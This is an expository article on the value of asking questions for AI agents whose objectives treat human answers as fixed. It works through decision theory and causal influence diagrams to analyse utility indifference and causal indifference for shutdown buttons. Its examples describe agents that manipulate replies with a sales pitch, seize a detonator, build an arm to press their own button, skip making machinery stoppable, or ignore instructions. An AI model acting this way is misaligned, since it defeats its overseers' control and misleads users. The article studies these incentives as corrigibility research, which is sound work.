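# Whether a Question Has Value to an Agent Whose Objective Treats Human Answers as Fixed

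## What a question is worth and what it means to treat an answer as fixed

In decision theory, the value of information is how much a decision maker gains by learning something before choosing. It equals the increase in the highest achievable expected utility when the decision maker can observe a variable first. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Asking a person a question is one way to observe a variable, so the same measure applies to questions. It is awkward to apply, however, to a family of objectives proposed for artificial agents that score the agent as if its acts did not change what people say. Scoring the agent this way removes its reason to manipulate people, but also seems to remove its reason to ask them anything.

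Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the theory in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Howard noted that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so news of two equally likely events carries the same amount of information, even if one is losing all one's money on the stock market and the other is having whale steak for supper. A decision maker also cares about consequences. Howard therefore imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal some uncertain quantity. The offer is worth the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it.

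Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without further knowledge, the best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost beforehand adds only 1/96 to the expected profit. Learning the rival bid adds 27/96, doubling it, although the range of that bid is only twice as wide. The rival bid is worth more to know because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low, whereas knowing its own cost doesn't help the company predict whether it will win.

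### A worked example

An assistant must deliver version A or version B of a piece of work. The person who ordered it prefers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The right version scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Before delivering, the assistant can ask a neutral question ("Which do you want?"), which subtracts 1 from the score. The person's reply names the preferred version with probability 0.9.

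Without asking, the assistant expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from delivering A and 4 from delivering B. It delivers A and expects 6.

If the assistant asks, it can choose after hearing the reply. The person replies "A" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. After that reply, the probability that A is right is 0.54/0.58, about 0.93, so delivering A has an expected score of 9.31. The person replies "B" with probability 0.42. After that reply, the probability that B is right is 0.36/0.42, about 0.86, so delivering B has an expected score of 8.57. The expected score with the question is therefore 0.58 × 9.31 + 0.42 × 8.57 = 9. The value of information is 9 − 6 = 3, and subtracting the 1-point penalty for asking leaves a net gain of 2.

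Textbooks still use the names that Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) gave these quantities in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. The 3 is the expected value of sample information, and the 2 is the expected net gain of sampling. A perfectly reliable reply would raise the expected score to 10, so the expected value of perfect information is 4, and no question about the preference can be worth more than that. Subtracting the cost assumes, as Raiffa and Schlaifer state explicitly, that total utility is the utility of the final act minus the cost of the inquiry.

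The value of asking is a net figure, the expected utility of the best plan that includes the question minus that of the best plan without it. Here it is 8 − 6 = 2. This equals the value of information minus the utility lost by asking, because the neutral question only brings in a reply. Other questions have further effects, so the two figures can differ.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of the value of information: the increase in expected utility it brings, and the most one should pay for it. These can differ for a decision maker who is sensitive to risk. They agree here because the assistant maximises its expected score and the penalty for asking is in the same units.

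Raiffa and Schlaifer also calculate the value of each reply separately. If the person says "A", the assistant delivers what it would have delivered anyway, so the reply is worth 0. If the person says "B", the assistant switches from an act with an expected score of 1.43 to one with 8.57, a gain of 7.14. The person says "B" with probability 0.42, so the question is worth 0.42 × 7.14 = 3, all of it from the reply that changes what the assistant delivers.

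A question can therefore be informative and still have no value. If the assistant had begun with a probability of 0.95 that the person prefers A, a reply of "B" would raise the probability of B from 0.05 to about 0.32, but the assistant would still deliver A. The value of information would be 0 and the value of asking would be −1. Howard makes the same point in "The Used Car Buyer", a teaching case in the same collection. A mechanic has found a fault in a car's transmission and offers to test the differential for another $4. The buyer's best move is to take the car with a guarantee regardless of the second test's result, so the test is not worth paying for.

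The figures also depend on the assistant's own probabilities. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that these calculations use a probability measure both to rank the acts and to weight the average over what one might learn. Where the evidence supports a range of measures, the value of information has a range too. If the assistant can only place the probability of A between 0.6 and 0.8, the value of the neutral question ranges from 3 at 0.6 down to 1 at 0.8, where the question is only just worth asking.

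### Why free information cannot hurt

The value of information is never negative when observing is free and changes nothing else. Write U for utility, a for an act and X for the variable to observe. Then:

E[ maxₐ E(U | a, X) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ E(U | a, X) ] = maxₐ E(U | a)

The left side lets the decision maker pick the best act for each value of X, while the right side requires a single act for all of them. Someone who can pick separately can still pick the same act every time, so the left side cannot be smaller. In the example, the assistant could deliver A whatever the person says and still expect 6 before costs. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines and describes the result as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, which ranks sources of information by their usefulness to every possible decision maker.

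The guarantee holds only if the decision maker maximises expected utility and the observation leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. Iskandar mentions a result by Peter Wakker that other kinds of preference can make information unwelcome, and a question that changes the answer can break the second condition. The guarantee also applies to the value of the information (the 3), not to the value of asking (the 2), which is negative when the question costs more than the information is worth.

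### The example as a causal influence diagram

An influence diagram depicts a decision problem, with arrows joining decisions, uncertain quantities and utilities. Howard and Matheson presented it as a description that a computer can process and a person without mathematical training can read. An arrow into an uncertain quantity means its probabilities may depend on the item at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision means the decision maker knows the item at the tail when choosing.

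In these original diagrams, an arrow between two uncertain quantities need not point from cause to effect. Howard and Matheson show that the arrow can often be reversed, because "the reply depends on the preference" and "the preference depends on the reply" describe the same joint probabilities equally well. Such arrows don't reliably show what an agent can influence, so *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which the arrows follow the causal structure of the environment. The paper calls an arrow into a decision an information link. A variable that a decision can affect, directly or through other variables, is a descendant of that decision.

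The assistant's problem has five variables.

| Variable | Kind | Arrows come from | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | decision | none | ask, or stay silent |
| Preference | chance | none | A (0.6) or B (0.4) |
| Reply | chance | Ask, Preference | "A", "B", or no reply |
| Deliver | decision | Reply | A or B |
| Score | utility | Ask, Preference, Deliver | 10 or 0, less 1 for asking |

The arrow from Reply to Deliver is an information link. There is no arrow from Preference to Deliver because the assistant cannot observe the person's preference directly, so a question might help. Reply is a descendant of Ask, because the person replies only if the assistant asks, but it is not a descendant of Deliver, which comes later. Preference is not a descendant of Ask or Deliver.

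The diagram gives a second way to find the value of information. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if deleting its information link lowers the best achievable utility. Suppose the assistant has asked and paid. With the link from Reply to Deliver, its expected utility is 8. Without the link, the person still answers, but the assistant has to deliver as if it had not heard, and its expected utility is 5, a drop of 3, as before. To find the value of something the agent does not yet observe, one adds a link and makes the same comparison. Everitt and colleagues define this second test only for variables the decision cannot affect.

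*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, gives a parallel example. A system recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Activity corresponds to the person's preference, and the step count to their reply. The example also includes a rough estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the steps alone. This estimate carries information about activity, but it is worth nothing to a system that already has the step count. By the same reasoning, a summary of the person's reply is worth nothing to an assistant that has read the reply.

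### Why designers cut influence out of the objective

So far the assistant's score has depended on what the person really prefers. Designers can rarely measure that, but they can measure what people say, click or approve. An agent scored on those responses gains by influencing them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Agent Incentives* with a system that chooses posts for a user and is scored on clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, since polarising posts may make the user's clicks easier to predict. The designers want the system to get clicks without influencing the user's opinions, but the clicks count equally towards its score either way.

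A small change to the running example shows the same incentive. Suppose the score is 10 if the person says, after delivery, "that is the one I wanted", and 0 otherwise. Without any influence from the assistant, the person says this exactly when the version is right, so the best honest plan is still to ask and follow the reply, for a net score of 8. Now suppose a confident sales pitch on delivery would get the person to say it every time, with no deduction from the score. The assistant can then score 10 by skipping the question and delivering A with the pitch, even though A is the wrong version four times in ten.

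One remedy is for the designers to score the assistant as if the person would say the same thing whatever the assistant did. The pitch then adds nothing to the assistant's score, because its only effect was on what the person said, and the objective leaves that effect out. Objectives of this type differ a good deal in how they implement the "as if", but all are meant to make influencing people useless to the agent.

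Even a neutral question affects what a person says, because it prompts a reply. This leads to a possible argument against asking. The question is worth 3 only because the reply may change what the assistant delivers, and the reply arrives only because the assistant asked. If the objective scores the assistant as if its acts did not change what people say, then the reply counts as the same whether or not the assistant asks. Asking then brings no benefit and still lowers the score by 1, so the assistant expects 5 from asking and 6 from silence, and it delivers A without asking. On this argument, a rule against manipulation would produce an assistant that never consults the person it works for and delivers the wrong version 40 percent of the time, when asking would have reduced that to 10 percent.

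### Three meanings of "fixed"

The argument relies on the objective holding the answer fixed, and "fixed" can mean at least three things here. An answer can be fixed because the agent already knows it, because something outside the model has set it, or because the agent's actions do not affect it. The solution to the puzzle depends on which meaning the objective uses.

Suppose first that the assistant already knows the answer, for example because the person wrote "A, please" in the original order, and that these words are as reliable as a reply to the neutral question would be. In the diagram, an information link runs from those words to the delivery, and the assistant did not have to ask to get it. The probability of A is 0.93. If the person would only repeat the same words, asking costs 1 and the assistant learns nothing. The case against asking is correct here, and it does no harm because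 the assistant already has the benefit of the answer.

Setting an answer from outside is a different operation, which causal modellers call an intervention and write do(H=h), where H is the human's answer and h is the value it takes. Everitt and colleagues use Judea Pearl's definition, in which an intervention replaces the rule that normally determines a variable's value with a constant. The variable then no longer depends on any of its usual causes. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that an intervention on a variable affects its descendants but not its ancestors.

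If the assistant asks and hears "B", the probability that the person prefers B rises from 0.4 to 0.86, and the assistant should deliver B. If someone instead sets the reply to "B" by intervention, without consulting the person, that probability stays at 0.4, and the assistant should deliver A and expect a value of 6. The intervention stops the assistant from influencing the reply, but it also stops the person's preference from influencing it, and the reply was worth hearing only because it depended on that preference.

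In the third meaning, an answer is fixed because it is not a descendant of the agent's decision, so nothing the agent does will alter it. The agent may still not know what the answer is. Howard's bidding problem depends on both conditions. Howard assumes that neither the company's cost nor the lowest rival bid depends on what the company bids, and finds that knowing the two amounts is worth 29/96, more than the company's expected profit without that knowledge. The person's preference is fixed in the same way, and learning it is worth 4.

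Whether an answer is unaffected is independent of whether it is known. The rival bid is unaffected but unknown. After the sales pitch, the assistant knows exactly what the person will say because it caused them to say it.

The reply is harder to classify because it is a descendant of Ask. But asking determines only whether there is a reply. If the question is neutral, the reply's content depends on the preference and on whatever makes people misstate their wishes one time in ten. It therefore helps to distinguish the reply from the potential answer, which is what the person would say if asked, whether or not the assistant asks. The models that Everitt and colleagues use can include the potential answer as a variable. They place all chance in background factors outside the agent's control, and the values of those factors determine what would happen in every hypothetical case. Everitt and colleagues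 do not apply this to questions, but it follows that asking the neutral question reveals a potential answer that existed before the assistant acted and is not a descendant of Ask.

An objective could hold the potential answer constant while leaving the assistant uncertain about what it is. The assistant would then gain nothing by trying to change the answer but could still gain 3 by hearing it.

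## Why value of information is undefined for something the agent's own act affects

The add-a-link test for value of information (Definition 8 in *Agent Incentives* by Everitt and colleagues) excludes descendants of the decision, so it does not apply to the reply when the assistant is deciding whether to ask.

The restriction exists because the new link would create a loop. An arrow already runs from Ask to Reply, so a link from Reply back to Ask would make each depend on the other. The models behind these diagrams compute each variable from its parents, starting with the variables that have none, so neither Ask nor Reply could be computed before the other.

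Suppose the assistant could see the reply before choosing whether to ask, and followed the rule "ask if and only if there is no reply". If it asks, there is a reply, so the rule requires silence. If it stays silent, there is no reply, so the rule requires asking. No course of events fits the rule. Under the opposite rule, "ask if and only if there is a reply", two courses of events fit equally well, and the model gives no probability for either. Neither rule has an expected utility, so there is no best achievable value to compare with the 8 that the assistant can expect without seeing the reply first. The value of the reply for the decision to ask is therefore undefined rather than zero. A value of zero would mean that the assistant could see the reply first and would do no better for it.

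Decision analysts knew of this restriction long before anyone applied it to AI. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, states the general rule that nobody can observe a descendant of a decision before making the decision, because the decision can affect it. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, explain the rule by defining the "fixed set" as the variables that would take the same value whatever the decision maker chose, and argue that only these can be observed beforehand. (Both papers date from the 1990s and went online in 2013.) The rule applies even to Howard's clairvoyant, who can foresee the future only conditionally on what the decision maker will do. If the assistant wanted to know the reply in advance, the clairvoyant could tell it at most something like "B if you ask, nothing if you don't".

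Statistical independence from the decision is not enough to put a variable in the fixed set. In Heckerman and Shachter's example of a bet on a fair coin, the bet affects whether one wins, since anyone who wins with heads would have lost with tails. But the chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Adding an arrow from the win to the bet would then create no loop, and the calculation would give a value of zero for learning whether one won before betting, which is impossible. The restriction therefore works as intended only if the arrows show what the decision affects.

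### One reply, two decisions

The reply is a descendant of Ask but not of Deliver, so its value of information is undefined when the agent chooses whether to ask but well defined when it chooses what to deliver.

Applying Definition 8 to Deliver requires settling the other decision first. If the assistant has already asked, Deliver is the only decision left, and the reply is worth the 3 points found earlier. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a version for several decisions. It compares the best expected utility with and without the link from the variable to one particular decision, and lets the agent revise its whole policy in each case. The variable must not be a descendant of that decision, but it may be a descendant of others.

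Their version gives a different number for the example. With the link from Reply to Deliver, the best policy is to ask and follow the reply, for a value of 8. Without the link, the assistant would have no reason to ask because it could not use the reply, so it would deliver A without asking, for a value of 6. The reply is therefore worth 2 to the delivery while the assistant can still decide not to ask, and 3 once it has asked.

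A coarser diagram can leave the reply's value undefined at every decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that a single decision node can represent the choice of a complete policy in a sequential task. If one node covered both asking and delivering, the reply would be a descendant of the only decision in the diagram. The reply would be as useful as ever, but the diagram would contain no later decision for it to inform. The value of asking would still be defined, because it only compares complete plans. "Ask and follow the reply" still scores 8 and "deliver A without asking" still scores 6.

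### A test that needs only the diagram

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram's arrows alone can sometimes show that a variable is worthless (Theorem 9). One adds the information link and looks for a path along which the variable could carry information, beyond what the decision maker already observes, about a utility that the decision affects. The variable has value in at least one problem with that diagram if such a path exists, and in none otherwise.

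Whether a path is open depends on what the decision maker observes. Observing the middle variable in a chain of causes blocks the path, and so does observing a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless the decision maker observes it or something downstream of it.

Once the assistant has asked, the reply could be valuable for the delivery decision, because a path runs from Reply back to Preference, which the assistant cannot observe, and on to Score. Suppose we add a variable called Slip, which records whether the person is about to misstate their wishes and affects only the reply. Before the assistant hears the reply, knowing Slip is useless because it gives no information about which version the person wants. Hearing the reply opens the path from Slip to Preference. If the assistant hears "B" and knows the person misspoke, it can infer that they want A. After the reply, knowing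 Slip raises the assistant's expected score from 8 to 9, so Slip is worth 1 then and 0 before.

An open path does not guarantee that an observation has positive value in a given problem. When the assistant begins 95 percent sure that the person wants A, the diagram is the same as before but the reply has no value. An open path shows that the utility may depend on the variable, but showing that observing the variable can change how well the agent does requires a further argument. Everitt and colleagues fault an earlier proof attempt by Nielsen and Jensen (1999) for missing this distinction, and they supply the further argument by constructing, for every open path, a problem in which the observation has positive value.

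The test cannot settle anything about Reply and Ask, because its first step is to add the link that closes the loop.

### Replacing the reply with a potential answer

Following the clairvoyant's conditional forecast, one can replace the reply, which depends on what the assistant does, with a variable that lists the reply under each possible act. Decision analysts say that a diagram built this way is in Howard canonical form. Heckerman and Shachter's definition requires the diagram to be causal and every chance variable downstream of a decision to be fully determined by its parents. The uncertainty moves into new variables that no decision affects.

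Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with a person deciding whether to smoke. Lung cancer is a descendant of the decision, so its value of information is undefined. They replace it with a variable that has four values: the person gets cancer only if they smoke, only if they don't, in both cases, or in neither. This variable describes how the person's body would respond to either choice, and the decision to smoke does not change it. No one can observe the variable directly, but a test of how susceptible the lungs are to tobacco smoke would give evidence about it. The variable's value of information is therefore an upper limit on what such a test is worth.

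In their longer paper, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter call these new variables mapping variables. They call a variable "unresponsive" if the decisions cannot alter it, and they prove that the mapping variables used in canonical form are unresponsive. A drawback of the method is that a variable with *r* possible values that depends on *q* possible choices has up to *r* to the power *q* mappings, each of which needs a probability.

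Redrawing the diagram takes little work for the reply. Two choices and three possible replies allow nine mappings, but silence never brings a reply and the neutral question always does. Only two mappings therefore have nonzero probability: "A" if asked and nothing otherwise (0.58), and "B" if asked and nothing otherwise (0.42). They differ only in the potential answer, which is what the person would say if asked. In the redrawn diagram, the potential answer depends on the person's preference, and the potential answer and the decision to ask together determine the reply. Neither of the assistant's decisions affects the potential answer, so the value of learning it is well defined for both.

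| Variable | Decision it informs | Best score with the link | Best score without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Ask | none | 8 | undefined |
| Reply | Deliver, after asking | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reply | Deliver, asking optional | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Potential answer | Ask | 8.58 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Potential answer | Deliver, asking ruled out | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Potential answer | Deliver, asking optional | 9 | 8 | 1 |

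The 0.58 comes from an assistant that learns the potential answer before choosing whether to ask, but remembers only the reply when it delivers. Its best policy is to stay silent when the potential answer is "A", ask when it is "B", and deliver A after silence. It makes the same deliveries as before and saves the fee 58 percent of the time. In the last row, free access to the potential answer replaces a question the assistant would otherwise have paid to ask, so the access is worth exactly the fee.

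Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that statisticians have criticised quantities that combine the results of incompatible acts, because no experiment can test the assumptions needed to estimate them. For example, nobody can both smoke and not smoke to compare the outcomes. Potential answers are open to the same criticism, but the choice between asking and staying silent mostly escapes it, because everyone knows that the person says nothing when nobody asks. Asking therefore reveals the whole mapping from the agent's act to the person's answer. The criticism does apply to a choice between two wordings of the same question, because asking one may change how the person would have answered the other. The method also assumes that the person has an answer to reveal, which is not true of everyone.

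Everitt and colleagues consider canonical form too limited for some of their purposes because it supports counterfactual reasoning only about what is downstream of decisions. A reply is downstream of the decision to ask, so this limit doesn't matter here.

In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, Matheson and Matheson (2005) connect canonical form with the practical valuation of tests and other interventions. They treat observing a variable and controlling it as two ways of modifying a decision problem. An idealisation they call purity leads to canonical form, and a second property, quality, rates imperfect interventions from 0 to 1. They warn that a perfect intervention can be worth a great deal when a somewhat imperfect one is worth little. The same is true in the running example, where a reply that names the preferred version with probability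 *q* is worth 10*q* − 6 when *q* is at least 0.6. A perfect reply is worth 4, one that is right 70 percent of the time just covers the 1-point fee, and one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing.

### The value of asking as a value of information

The potential answer lets us state what a question is worth without linking a decision to its own consequences. In the following derivation from the definitions above, R is the potential answer, d is the version delivered, u is the 10 or 0 points that the delivery earns, and c is the cost of asking.

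Best plan with the question: E[ max_d E(u | d, R) ] − c = 9 − 1 = 8

Best plan without it: max_d E(u | d) = 6

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

value of asking = { E[ max_d E(u | d, R) ] − max_d E(u | d) } − c = 3 − 1 = 2.

The expression in braces is the potential answer's value of information for the delivery, computed for an assistant that cannot ask. So the value of asking is the potential answer's value for that later decision, minus the cost of asking.

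The equation assumes that the question reveals the potential answer as it already stood and affects the score only through the cost and the later delivery. It also assumes that the assistant chooses the delivery after hearing the reply, that the objective scores that delivery against the person's preference, and that the potential answer remains evidence about that preference. If an objective breaks any of these assumptions, the two sides of the equation may not be equal.

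For an ordinary agent that meets these conditions, the equation shows why the argument against asking fails. Asking doesn't change the potential answer, but it lets the assistant learn it in time for the delivery.

Survey statisticians have long relied on the same distinction. Heckerman and Shachter trace unobserved potential outcomes to a 1923 work by Jerzy Neyman on estimating how different crops would have done on a plot where only one of them grew. A paper Neyman published in 1934 became a foundation of modern survey sampling. In that tradition, each member of the population has a fixed value, and only the choice of whom to ask is random. Suppose 600 of a firm's 1,000 customers would say "A" if asked. Surveying 100 customers chosen at random changes none of those answers, but the firm still learns roughly what share would say "A", with a standard error of just under 5 percentage points.

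### Longer sequences of decisions

An assistant that works with someone over a long period makes many decisions, with replies arriving between them. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the test based on arrows to such sequences, provided the diagram is "soluble", meaning that the agent can choose its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past acts and observations always meets this condition. The test removes information links that cannot carry anything useful, one at a time, since removing one may show that another is useless too. A link from a chance variable can have value in some problem with that diagram exactly when it remains at the end.

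The running example is not soluble as first drawn, because no link runs from Ask to Deliver. Adding that link doesn't change the numbers, because the assistant can already tell whether it asked from the presence of a reply. The link makes the diagram soluble, and the test then shows that the reply can be valuable for the delivery decision.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a model in which, at each step, a person suggests an action and an AI system then chooses what to do. Each suggestion can have value for the choice that follows it, which supports an earlier claim that such a system can learn from a person's orders what that person wants. The system's first action may well influence the second suggestion by changing the situation the person responds to. The second suggestion's value is therefore undefined for the first action, though it is still defined for the second.

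Their result leaves out the value of remembering one's own past decisions. This value is often zero, because an agent that planned to do a particular thing doesn't need a reminder that it did, but a past decision can also carry information. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent sees a coin, makes a first choice, and then has to name the side that landed up without seeing the coin again. If the agent can see its first choice, it can use that choice to record the side and always be right. If it can't, it is right half the time, so remembering the choice is worth 0.5. The assistant that asks only when the potential answer is "B" does something similar, since it can later infer from not having asked that it should deliver A.

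Carey and colleagues prove that observations can have value in many diagrams that are not soluble, including the one for the coin. They do this by showing that one condition of the strongest existing test for worthless observations is necessary across a wide class of diagrams. It is still not known whether all of the test's conditions are necessary. The question matters for human oversight because, as they note, an agent can receive an instruction and still ignore it. If no observation that carries the instruction to the agent's decision has value, at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction.

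## Objectives that set the human's answer by intervention

Researchers first tried to make an agent indifferent to a human's answer in work on switching off AI systems. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which it would not have if it were indifferent to the outcome.

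Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the problem as a causal influence diagram. The agent makes a first decision, a person gives an instruction H (1 for "carry on", 0 for "shut down"), and the agent then makes a second decision. The designers supply two utility functions, called N and S here. N measures success at the agent's normal task, and S rewards shutting down.

### Utility indifference

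Carey and Everitt's Algorithm 1, utility indifference, has three steps. Here π₁ is the agent's policy for its first decision and π₂ its policy for the second.

1. g(π₁) = the π₂ that maximises E[ H·N + (1 − H)·S ]
2. f(π₁) = E[ N | H=1 ] − E[ S | H=0 ], with the agent following π₁ and then g(π₁)
3. Choose π₁ and π₂ to maximise E[ H·N + (1 − H)·(S + f(π₁)) ]

H works as a switch, so only N counts after "carry on" and only S after "shut down". Step 1 finds how the agent would act at its second decision. Step 2 computes how much better off it expects to be after "carry on" than after "shut down". Step 3 pays it that difference whenever the person says "shut down". If a plan earns 10 when work continues and 2 when it stops, the payment is 8. (Carey and Everitt print N instead of S in the last line, probably a misprint. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, have the shutdown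 utility there, and the two sides balance only with it.)

Because of the compensating term, the agent's expected utility is E[ N | H=1 ] whichever instruction it receives. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the probability of a shutdown. They also prove that it makes its first decision exactly as if it were maximising N and believed that nobody would press the shutdown button.

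Soares and colleagues illustrate the harm that belief can do with an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but it won't spend any effort on this, even if S is much lower when the machines keep running. If they fail to stop, S falls and the compensating term rises to offset the loss. The agent therefore gains nothing from being able to treat the two instructions differently.

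### Causal indifference

Algorithm 2, causal indifference, has one line:

Choose π₁ and π₂ to maximise E[ N | do(H=1) ] + E[ S | do(H=0) ]

The first term of the objective is the normal utility the agent would expect if something outside the model set the instruction to "carry on". The second is the shutdown utility it would expect if something outside the model set the instruction to "shut down". The probability that the person gives either instruction does not appear in the objective, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Designers who care more about one case can give its term more weight.

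The agent has to do well in both cases with the same first decision. If it builds machines that cannot stop, it loses in the second term and receives no offsetting reward. It therefore has a reason to prepare for an instruction but no reason to influence it. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, which ignores an action's effects along chosen causal paths.

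### Conditioning and intervening

Utility indifference conditions on the answer H=1, while causal indifference sets H=1 by intervention. Conditioning keeps only the cases in which the person gives that answer, along with whatever led them to give it. An intervention keeps all the cases and overrides the answer in each, so the answer no longer depends on the agent's act or the person's reasons.

Soares and colleagues show how conditioning can go wrong. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected payoff given an unpressed button is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Setting the button to "unpressed" by intervention removes this incentive, because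 the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. Jessica Taylor, who worked on both kinds of objective, makes the same distinction in a comment on *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. Critics call this trick the "infinite improbability drive", and it affects the version that conditions but not the causal one.

The running example shows a different drawback of intervening. The figures below are derived from the two algorithms, with the person's reply in place of H.

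Suppose first that the reply is only evidence. The assistant scores 10 for delivering the version the person prefers, whatever they said, so the same utility function applies after either reply. A reply set by intervention leaves the probability that the person prefers A at 0.6, so the assistant delivers A whichever reply it sees, and seeing the reply has no value. The assistant expects 5 from asking and 6 from not asking, so it doesn't ask, and the argument against asking is correct for this objective.

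If the objective conditions on the reply being "A", the expected score from staying silent is undefined, because a silent assistant never receives a reply. Conditioning on the potential answer, the one the person would give if asked, avoids this problem because that answer exists whether or not the assistant asks. Given that the potential answer is "A", the probability that the person prefers A is 0.93, and the assistant expects a score of 9.31 from delivering A without asking and 8.31 from asking first. The answer is still good evidence about the preference, but the objective already takes it as given, so asking adds no information.

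The full utility indifference algorithm gives less uniform results, because only the first decision, whether to ask, assumes an answer. The assistant chooses what to deliver using its real beliefs. Suppose "A" is the "carry on" answer. A silent assistant delivers A and expects 9.31, which includes a compensatory term of 7.88 in every case where the person would have said "B" and will probably receive the wrong version. Asking would bring 8.31, so the assistant stays silent. Now suppose "B" is the "carry on" answer. A silent assistant would still deliver A, because A is more likely to be right, but this would score only 1.43 under the objective. Asking would bring 7.57, so the assistant asks in order to make its delivery match the answer its first decision assumed.

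### Answers that decide the goal

A shutdown instruction can do more than give evidence about what the person wants. In both algorithms, it determines which utility function applies. The running example can work this way too. Let the assistant score 10 for delivering A if the reply is "A", and 10 for delivering B if the reply is "B", whatever the person privately prefers. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two replies, causal indifference maximises

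0.6 × E[ score for delivering A | do(reply = "A") ] + 0.4 × E[ score for delivering B | do(reply = "B") ]

less 1 if the assistant asks. An assistant that could not see the reply would deliver A and expect 6. One that sees it can follow it and expect 10, so seeing the reply is worth 4. The intervention leaves this value intact. It cuts the reply off from its causes, but the reply matters here because of what the objective attaches to it, and its causes are irrelevant.

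In the model the assistant uses to plan, the intervention supplies a reply whether or not the assistant asks for one, and staying silent scores 10 while asking scores 9. The assistant therefore stays silent and waits for a reply that never comes. The objective doesn't determine what the assistant should do then, because neither of its terms covers a case with no reply. If the assistant falls back on the weights, it delivers A.

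The designers could fix this by intervening on the potential answer instead. The assistant would then hear the answer only if it asked, and would expect 9 from asking and 6 from not asking. The same change doesn't help when the answer is only evidence, because setting the potential answer also makes it independent of the person's preference.

| Role of the answer | What the objective does | Best score with asking | Best score without | Value of asking |
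|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the preference | leaves the answer alone | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence of the preference | sets the reply | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Evidence of the preference | sets the potential answer | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Evidence of the preference | conditions on the potential answer "A" | 8.31 | 9.31 | −1 |
| Decides the goal | sets the reply | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Decides the goal | sets the potential answer | 9 | 6 | 3 |

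Each score is an estimate under one objective, so the scores aren't comparable between rows. An assistant that expects 10 from silence does no better in reality than one that expects 6.

### Taylor's three-sided die

Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to Taylor, who showed in 2016 how to imitate an intervention with a physical device. Before the moment when someone might press a button, a three-sided die comes up *a* with a very small probability ε, *b* with the same probability, and blank otherwise. On *a*, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. On *b*, a hidden mechanism pushes it down. On a blank, the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

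q·[die = a]·Uₐ + (1 − q)·[die = b]·U_b

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, Uₐ is the goal for an unpressed button, U_b is the goal for a pressed one, and q is a weight between 0 and 1.

A blank is by far the most likely result, but it adds nothing to this utility. The agent therefore cares only about the rare cases in which a mechanism controls the button, and in those cases pushing or guarding the button has no effect. Afterward, the agent sees the button's state and pursues the matching goal.

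Taylor observed that until then such an agent would gather resources and put off important decisions, "due to value of information". In the running example that value is 4 points, so an assistant whose goal depends on the reply would give up to 4 points to delay its delivery until the reply arrives, but would give up nothing to cause a reply. The value of waiting depends on the weights. Here it is 10 times the smaller weight, so it falls to 0.5 at q = 0.95. As q approaches 1, the objective becomes a variant of utility indifference, and the agent plans for only one answer.

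### Signs of the coming answer

The weights can also come from the agent's own behaviour. Taylor and Chris Olah proposed such an objective to make an agent ignore its effects through a chosen variable, such as a button. The objective calculates the probability of a button press from the agent's actual policy, then scores each alternative policy as if that probability would stay the same. A policy is acceptable if no alternative scores higher.

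A game from the discussion of this proposal shows how far such scores can depart from reality. An agent has ten steps, and in each it can make a paperclip or shut down for good. It can also press or destroy its shutdown button, but neither ever raises its score. People press the button if the agent makes eight paperclips. The agent scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one point per step spent shut down if somebody does. Making seven paperclips and then shutting down would score 7 for certain. The participants' solution is to shut down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise to make paperclips until people press the button. The objective values this at 50/9, or about 5.6. The agent actually scores 10/9, or about 1.1, because people press the button only when the agent keeps making paperclips.

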